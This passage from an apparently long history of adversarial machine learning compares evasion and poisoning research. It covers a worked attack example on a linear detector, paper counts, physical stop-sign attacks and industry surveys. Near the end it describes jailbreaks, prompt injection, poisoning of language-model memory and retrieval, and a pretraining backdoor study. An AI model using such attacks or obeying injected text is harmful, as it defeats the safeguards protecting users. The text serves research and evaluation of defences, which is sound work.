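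No comparable link connects either security paper to the discovery in image networks. The paper by Szegedy and colleagues has no authors in common with the security papers, and none of its 13 references concerns attacks on learning systems. Most are about deep networks and computer vision, and one is about explaining individual classification decisions. The lack of citations does not prove that the group was unaware of the security research. But the 2012 email rules out the published evasion paper as the source of the discovery, and if Szegedy's memory of 2011 is right, the SVM poisoning paper could not have been the source either.

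### What the image papers added

The neural networks that Biggio and colleagues had attacked were small, with one hidden layer and about 100 input features. Szegedy and colleagues attacked AlexNet and a network with about a billion parameters that was trained on around 10 million images from YouTube.

They also found that the changes could be invisible. Visibility hardly matters for PDF files, because nobody reads a file by counting its keywords, and the altered digits in the 2013 security paper had changed visibly. An invisible change to a photograph showed that a network could treat two images as different when they look the same to people, which matters even if nobody is attacking the network. The errors also transferred between models with different numbers of layers and different training images, which made them harder to dismiss as accidents of one network.

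Biggio and Roli themselves describe a problem that older defences did not solve. A deep network can compute very different features for two almost identical images. Their group studied this on the iCub, a humanoid robot whose vision system passes features from a deep network to a classifier that recognises 28 kinds of object. The group used an SVM as the classifier and had it reject any image whose features lay far from those of the training examples.

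This rule worked against small changes to the image. With larger changes, the image's features became indistinguishable from those of the attacker's target class, although the picture still did not look like a different object. In one example, the robot mistook a laundry detergent for a cup. No classifier can separate two objects whose features are the same, so Biggio and Roli conclude that designers have to retrain or redesign the deeper layers. This supports Goodfellow's view that the earlier work on securing convex models is "very different from securing neural nets".

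### The smallest change and the most confident error

The two groups also stated the attacker's problem differently in 2013. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that causes an error, while Biggio and colleagues looked for the most confident error within a budget. A linear detector with two features shows the difference. Suppose it computes

g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5

and flags an input as malicious if the score is above zero. The weight vector has length 5, so moving an input one unit straight towards the boundary lowers its score by 5. The attacker starts at (2, 1).

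| Attack | l2 change | Altered input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Smallest change | 1 | (1.4, 0.2) | 0 |
| Most confident error, budget 2 | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | −5 |

Both attacks move the input in the same direction because the detector is linear. The smallest change that reaches the decision boundary has length g(x)/‖w‖, and a change of length d in that direction lowers the score from g(x) to g(x) − d‖w‖.

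The size of the smallest change that fools this detector measures its sensitivity, and no change shorter than 1 can fool it. But an input on the boundary makes a fragile attack, since lowering the threshold to −1 catches it but not the input that scores −5. The more confident attack also transfers better. Suppose the attacker computed both inputs on a surrogate, and the real detector's score is 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 5. The real detector gives the smallest-change input a score of 1.2 and catches it, but gives the other −3.6 and misses it.

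An attack with a single fixed budget has the opposite weakness. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can only lower the first detector's score to 2.5, so the attack fails. To learn how much more the attacker needs, the tester has to repeat the attack with larger budgets, as Biggio and Roli recommend.

They argue that minimal attacks can give guarantees only against an average level of change. That is a fair criticism of studies that report only the average distance. Suppose two malicious files need changes of 1 and 3 to get past one detector, and changes of 2 each to get past another. The averages are equal, but an attacker limited to changes of 1.5 can get one file past the first detector and none past the second. A tester can avoid this problem by reporting every distance.

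Biggio and Roli also overstate what their curves show when they say the curves ensure a limit on how far performance can drop. That is true only if the attack finds the best solution at every budget. The attack does so for a linear detector, but their group's 2013 attack had stalled on neural networks that it could have evaded.

Neither formulation guarantees that the chosen distance matches what a real attacker can do. If the attacker in the example could only increase the two features, as with the PDF keywords, no budget would be large enough, because both weights are positive. Goodfellow calls attacks within a fixed distance a "toy game" for basic research. In his view, researchers limit the distance so they can assume the correct label has not changed, and the limit should be as large as that assumption allows. So he too rejects the idea that adversarial examples have to be minimal. He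 adds that a real attacker needs only one mistake and can then send the same input repeatedly, so a low average error rate may offer little protection.

### Whether poisoning research gave way

Adversarial examples drew more attention than poisoning, but researchers kept studying poisoning too. In 2022 the committee that gave the SVM paper its Test of Time award described poisoning attacks as "now widely studied", according to AIhub. The US standards institute NIST includes both evasion and poisoning in its taxonomy of the most widely studied and effective attacks on machine learning.

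Poisoning also remained a practical concern. Biggio and Roli cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because it had begun posting racist comments.

Deep networks replaced spam filters and SVMs as the usual targets of both poisoning and evasion research. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* found that the vast majority of poisoning papers concerned image classifiers. Researchers have also studied poisoning in audio, language processing, and federated learning, where many devices train a shared model.

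## Why research moved to deep networks and to images

After 2013, research on adversarial examples grew much faster than research on poisoning. Researchers studying adversarial examples mostly attacked deep networks, and most of those networks classified images. The usual attack, model and kind of data all changed within a few years, and these changes may have different causes.

### How large the shift was

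Biggio and Roli found more than 150 papers on adversarial examples on the preprint server arXiv from the two years before they wrote *Wild Patterns*. Nicholas Carlini kept the longest-running count, trying to list every such paper. His reading list for newcomers (Carlini, 2018), last updated in November 2019, links to more than 1,000. His full list held 13,697 when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. The total grew by an average of about 2,000 papers a year after 2019.

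A group at Waseda University has continued the list with a classifier trained on Carlini's entries. By 1 September 2026 it had added 2,806 papers, about 240 a month. The classifier may include more or fewer papers than Carlini would have, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign of a decline.

The list now covers much more than altered images. Of the 226 papers for August 2026, at least 13 mention jailbreaks or prompt injection in their titles. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, and prompt injection hides instructions in text the model reads. At least 18 titles mention poisoning or backdoors. In six of those papers, the attacker poisons a language model's stored memory or the documents it looks up, so "poisoning" no longer always refers to training data.

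Counts of poisoning papers are cruder. For *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, Qiu (2022) searched titles and abstracts on Google Scholar for "poison attack machine learning".

| 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 16 | 22 |

This search misses papers that use other words, such as "label contamination". A similar search of full texts found 3,789 papers for 2013 and only 2,263 for 2020, so most of the early ones probably had nothing to do with attacks on classifiers. Qiu's figures suggest that poisoning research began to grow around 2018, but they are a less reliable guide to its size, so comparing them with Carlini's list would not give a meaningful share. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review of more than 80 papers, also dates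 wide study of poisoning to the late 2010s, though the first work appeared in the mid-2000s.

Research on adversarial attacks clearly concentrates on images, though no single percentage measures how much. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) found more than 400 papers on adversarial attacks and defences at six leading conferences in three years. Some of these conferences specialise in vision, but even at the general machine learning ones, most of the papers tested their methods on image models. Work on tabular data, such as bank or network records, is far scarcer. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reports that it grew from 2018 to 2021 and then levelled off. The review's two largest groups of papers, from security venues and from AI venues, have 14 papers each.

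The Emerging Technology Observatory's broader count in *adversarial machine learning* found that China produced 8,984 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024, or 27% of the world total, which implies about 33,000 articles worldwide. Output from the United States fell by 9% over the period, while China's doubled and India's grew almost fivefold. By then the research no longer depended on the few American and European groups that had started it.

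### A target worth attacking

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among the program's five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who designed AlexNet, won with an error rate of 15.3% by averaging the predictions of seven deep networks. The runner-up, which combined several classifiers trained on hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2%. The margin was much larger than usual for such contests, and within a few years most vision researchers had switched to deep networks.

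Goodfellow argues that adversarial examples became interesting because image classifiers had become accurate. Before about 2013, classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that one more would not have surprised anyone. Once they approached human performance on some benchmarks, an error on a picture that looked unchanged needed explaining. Szegedy waited almost two years to follow up his discovery, which is consistent with this argument.

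Poisoning research also moved to deep networks, with back-gradient optimisation and BadNets in 2017, as we would expect if the new target drove the shift. The change of target therefore explains why researchers attacked networks instead of SVMs, but not why they preferred evasion to poisoning, because both attacks were possible on the new models.

In security, by contrast, researchers started attacking deep networks before such networks had clearly displaced older detectors. In 2016, Grosse and colleagues could not find a public neural-network detector to attack and had to train their own. Two years later, hand-designed features still seemed to give the best published results on malware. Security researchers were responding more to the research on images than to a change in the products they wanted to protect.

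### One gradient against many retrainings

Biggio and Roli note that gradient-based poisoning takes much more computation than evasion, because the attacker has to keep retraining the model.

Poisoning a deep network can take far more computation than evading one, as a rough calculation shows. An evasion attack on 10,000 test images, with 20 gradient steps on each, takes 200,000 gradient computations. Training a network on 50,000 images, with 100 passes through the data, takes 5 million. Improving a set of poisoned images in 100 steps, and retraining the network from scratch each time, takes 500 million, or 2,500 times as many as the evasion attack. Shortcuts reduce this number, but Lu and colleagues still needed 162 hours to compute their poison for one ResNet-18.

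Research on poisoning picked up around the time that attacks needing less computation appeared, which is what we would expect if the computation required had held it back. BadNets, in 2017, and the feature-collision attack of Shafahi and colleagues, in 2018, both created poisoned data without any retraining. Qiu's count rose from two papers to nine between those years. With numbers this small, the match could be a coincidence.

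The small amount of computation that evasion takes can't explain why research moved to images, however. Evading an SVM that classifies PDF files takes even less computation than evading a deep network, and researchers had known how to do it since 2013.

### Inputs that are easy to change and easy to grade

An attacker who alters an image can use it as it is, but one who alters the features of malware or an email still has to turn them into a working file. Research on network traffic has the same difficulty. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises an earlier study of practicality for considering only attacks on features.

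Images also made attacks easy to score. Researchers need to know the correct label for an altered image to tell whether a classifier got it wrong. Goodfellow points out that having people label every altered image would be slow and expensive. If researchers limit the distance between the altered image and the original, they can assume that the original label still applies, and a program can score thousands of attacks.

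This works only if the distance limit excludes real changes of class. Goodfellow compares a 4 and a 9 that are only 2.83 apart in l2 distance, while random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved a 4 by 4.8 without making it look like anything else. An l2 limit loose enough to allow the noise would also allow the 4 to become a 9. The l∞ distance reverses the order, with the noise at 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits at 0.76. A researcher can therefore set an l∞ limit of 0.3 and be fairly sure that every altered digit keeps its label. Goodfellow notes that this distance is useful mainly for recognising objects in images. For malware, a researcher would need a set of code changes that preserve what the program does, and checking a change would require more than subtracting one input from another.

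Finally, even a reader who knows nothing about machine learning can see the failure when two photographs that look identical have different labels underneath. Audio is also continuous, and researchers have fooled speech recognition with recordings 99% similar to the originals, but a reader cannot hear them in a printed paper.

Images already had these advantages before 2013. The SVM poisoning paper and the PDF evasion paper had both used handwritten digits, partly because readers could see what the attack had done. Neither led to much similar work on images. The convenience of images mattered only once people also cared about the models that classified them.

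### Tools, pretrained networks and a common score

Biggio and his colleagues had to derive the gradient of each classifier by hand. With modern deep learning software, the user specifies how the network computes its output, and the software derives the gradient using the chain rule. The fast gradient sign method then takes only a few lines of code. Researchers could also download trained networks, so they no longer needed the hardware to train one on ImageNet.

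Attack libraries further reduced the effort involved. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) mentions three that let users run published attacks on their own models: CleverHans, SecML and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

Most of the software tools came too late to have started the shift. Google released TensorFlow, one of the main packages, in November 2015, almost two years after Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper. Older packages could already compute gradients, but fewer people used them. The tools more plausibly explain the later growth in the number of papers, from a few hundred to many thousands.

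Agreement on the rules probably helped as much as the software. Once researchers attacked the same data sets with the same limits on the changes, they could show that a defence was better with a single number, and that an attack was better by lowering that number. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, take the number of papers that used these distances as evidence that measurable rules encourage follow-up work. Poisoning research had no comparable standard until Schwarzschild and colleagues introduced a benchmark in 2020.

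### A surprise about generalisation

Researchers who studied spam expected opponents and already knew that linear filters were easy to evade. But many deep learning researchers believed that their networks generalised well, and the altered photographs contradicted this.

This made adversarial examples a scientific problem even for people with no interest in attackers. Gilmer and colleagues list several follow-up papers that had no security motive. The 2021 vision survey found that about 74% of the papers at machine learning conferences dealt with defences, compared with 40% at vision conferences. It attributes the difference to the machine learning community caring more about making models robust than about finding new ways to fool them.

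Apart from the difference in the resources required, surprise is also the best available explanation for why researchers preferred studying evasion to poisoning. They expect a model trained on bad data to behave badly. An adversarial example shows a model failing after training on data that nobody tampered with, so the fault lies in the training method or the data itself. The explanations proposed since then, from linearity to superposition, all try to account for that failure, and the debate has produced many papers.

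### Road signs and face recognition

Early attacks changed image files, which left open whether an attacker who could not edit the pixels inside a car's camera could still fool its classifier. Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues addressed this in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) with stickers meant to make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign from many distances and angles. An ordinary adversarial example is computed for one picture and may fail when the camera moves, so they looked for a single change to the sign that worked on average over many photographs and simulated variations of them. They used a mask to confine the change to a few patches.

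Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made the classifier give the intended wrong answer in 100% of photographs taken from fixed positions and 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves on American road signs. They did not test a complete driving system, which would also have to find the sign in the scene and could combine many frames, a map and other sensors before deciding whether to stop.

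In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames that made face recognition mistake the wearer for someone else. This study and the one on the altered stop sign gave later researchers a reason to call their work urgent. Gilmer and colleagues describe the stop sign as perhaps the most common example in papers on defences. Attention was already growing by 2015, so neither study can have started the shift.

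### Whether anyone would attack this way

Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, examined how well this research served its stated purpose. They found well over fifty recent papers on defences that used nearly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image from the data and may change it by no more than a fixed distance. They looked for a real system whose attacker would face those rules but found no convincing example.

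They object to the stop sign example because the attacker has no reason to be subtle. An attacker can cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Designers of self-driving cars already have to cope with signs that the wind has blown down. The spectacle frames have a similar problem if a guard is watching, since a good disguise would fool the guard as well as the face recognition system.

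When real attackers do face a classifier, they usually have more freedom, because they must preserve the content but don't have to keep the image close to an original. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a thick border. A spammer can compose an image from scratch.

Gilmer and colleagues showed how much this matters by attacking the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. They ignored the l∞ limit and changed only the background around each digit. The digits remained easy to read, but accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused misclassification, typically after six tries.

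They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model makes a mistake. If a defence raises the error on ordinary images from 5% to 13%, the average number of tries falls from 20 to about 8. Many published defences raise that error, so by this measure they make a system easier to attack.

Goodfellow disagreed with his colleagues on this last point, and the paper prints his dissent. The number of errors matters less to an attacker, he argues, than whether they are easy to find, can be repeated and also fool other models. One gradient step finds an error in most undefended networks, although the inputs it produces make up a vanishingly small part of all possible images. He would choose between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images by a points and raises it on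 attacked images by b points. The defended model makes fewer mistakes overall if the attacked share of inputs, p, satisfies

p > a / (a + b)

A defence that loses 4 points of accuracy on clean inputs and gains 50 on attacked ones is worthwhile once about 7.4% of inputs are attacks. For one published ImageNet defence, the threshold was 7.1%. Goodfellow cautions that a better attack could shrink the gain and raise the threshold.

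He also defends the game with small changes as basic research, comparing it to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. In 2014, he and his colleagues hoped that a solution to this simple problem would carry over to harder ones. But according to the joint paper, by 2018 the best solutions came from training directly against the chosen distance and did not seem to protect against other kinds of change. In *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?*, Carlini also defends the research direction but worries about how often leading conferences accept defences that turn out to be broken.

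The objection is strong against papers that claim to make real systems safer, but weaker against papers that study why networks generalise as they do, which don't need a realistic attacker. Surprise at how networks generalise did much to draw people to the subject, so much of the research was probably never about security, even when the introductions mentioned risks to cars.

### What companies worry about

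Industry surveys also raise doubt about whether researchers chose the right attack. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations, 22 of them in fields such as security, finance, health care and government, and asked which attack would harm them most. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* surveyed 139 practitioners and asked an open question about their most pressing security problems before mentioning any attack. The table shows how many chose or named each attack.

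| Attack | Siva Kumar and colleagues, most harmful | *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, named unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 | 7 |
| Stealing a model | 6 | 1 |
| Backdoors | 4 | not listed |
| Recovering private training data from a model | 4 | not listed |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | 3 | not listed |
| Adversarial examples | 2 | 3 |

(The first column adds up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could choose only one attack.) Nobody chose adversarial examples on physical objects. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that this was because none of the organisations made cars or drones, and that poisoning ranked first partly because people remembered Tay, Microsoft's chatbot. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still describes the same mismatch, though it takes this from earlier work. Research concentrates on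 evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft.

These answers show how worried people were, and those people often knew little about the attacks. Only 5 of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of the subject, and one security analyst told the interviewers that it "looks futuristic". The 2025 paper cites another study in which 24% of practitioners had heard of none of the common attacks listed. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that concern was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning, although they surveyed only 12 people.

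Reported incidents do not support the ranking either, because there are too few of them. In the survey of 139 practitioners, three described an evasion attack that had happened and two described a poisoning attack. Two of the evasion cases were errors by self-driving cars that the respondents doubted were deliberate. In one of the poisoning cases, people labelling training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. In answer to the survey's open question, respondents mentioned ordinary security problems, such as access control, 35 times and all attacks on machine learning together 21 times.

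The surveys make it less likely that researchers turned to adversarial examples because industry asked for help with them. Dark Reading's *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems* reports that adversarial examples receive the most attention of any threat to machine learning systems, although they are only one type among the 78 threats that the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning identified.

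### What became harder with language models

Language models have given researchers more realistic attackers to study. People do try to jailbreak chatbots, and anyone can publish a web page that a model may later train on or read. Studying these attackers answers part of the criticism by Gilmer and colleagues, but researchers lose much of what made images convenient.

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr point out that ten years of work made slow progress even on small changes to images, a problem that was simple to state. They argue that the problems with language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate, and warn that another decade of research may bring little meaningful progress.

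Attacks on image classifiers are easier to score than jailbreaks. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the change to the image stays within the limit and the label is wrong, and a program can check both. A jailbreak succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer, but people disagree about which answers are harmful. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, which adds its errors to the result. The attacker also has no obvious limit and can write a prompt of any length or spread a request over a long conversation, so a defence that withstands every automatic attack may still fail against a person who keeps trying.

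Poisoning has also become harder to study because very few groups can afford to pretrain a large language model even once, whereas a researcher can retrain a digit classifier in minutes. Even the largest of the 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained was far smaller than the leading ones. Their backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is easy to measure, but most attackers would have more use for a backdoor that makes a model write plausible falsehoods.
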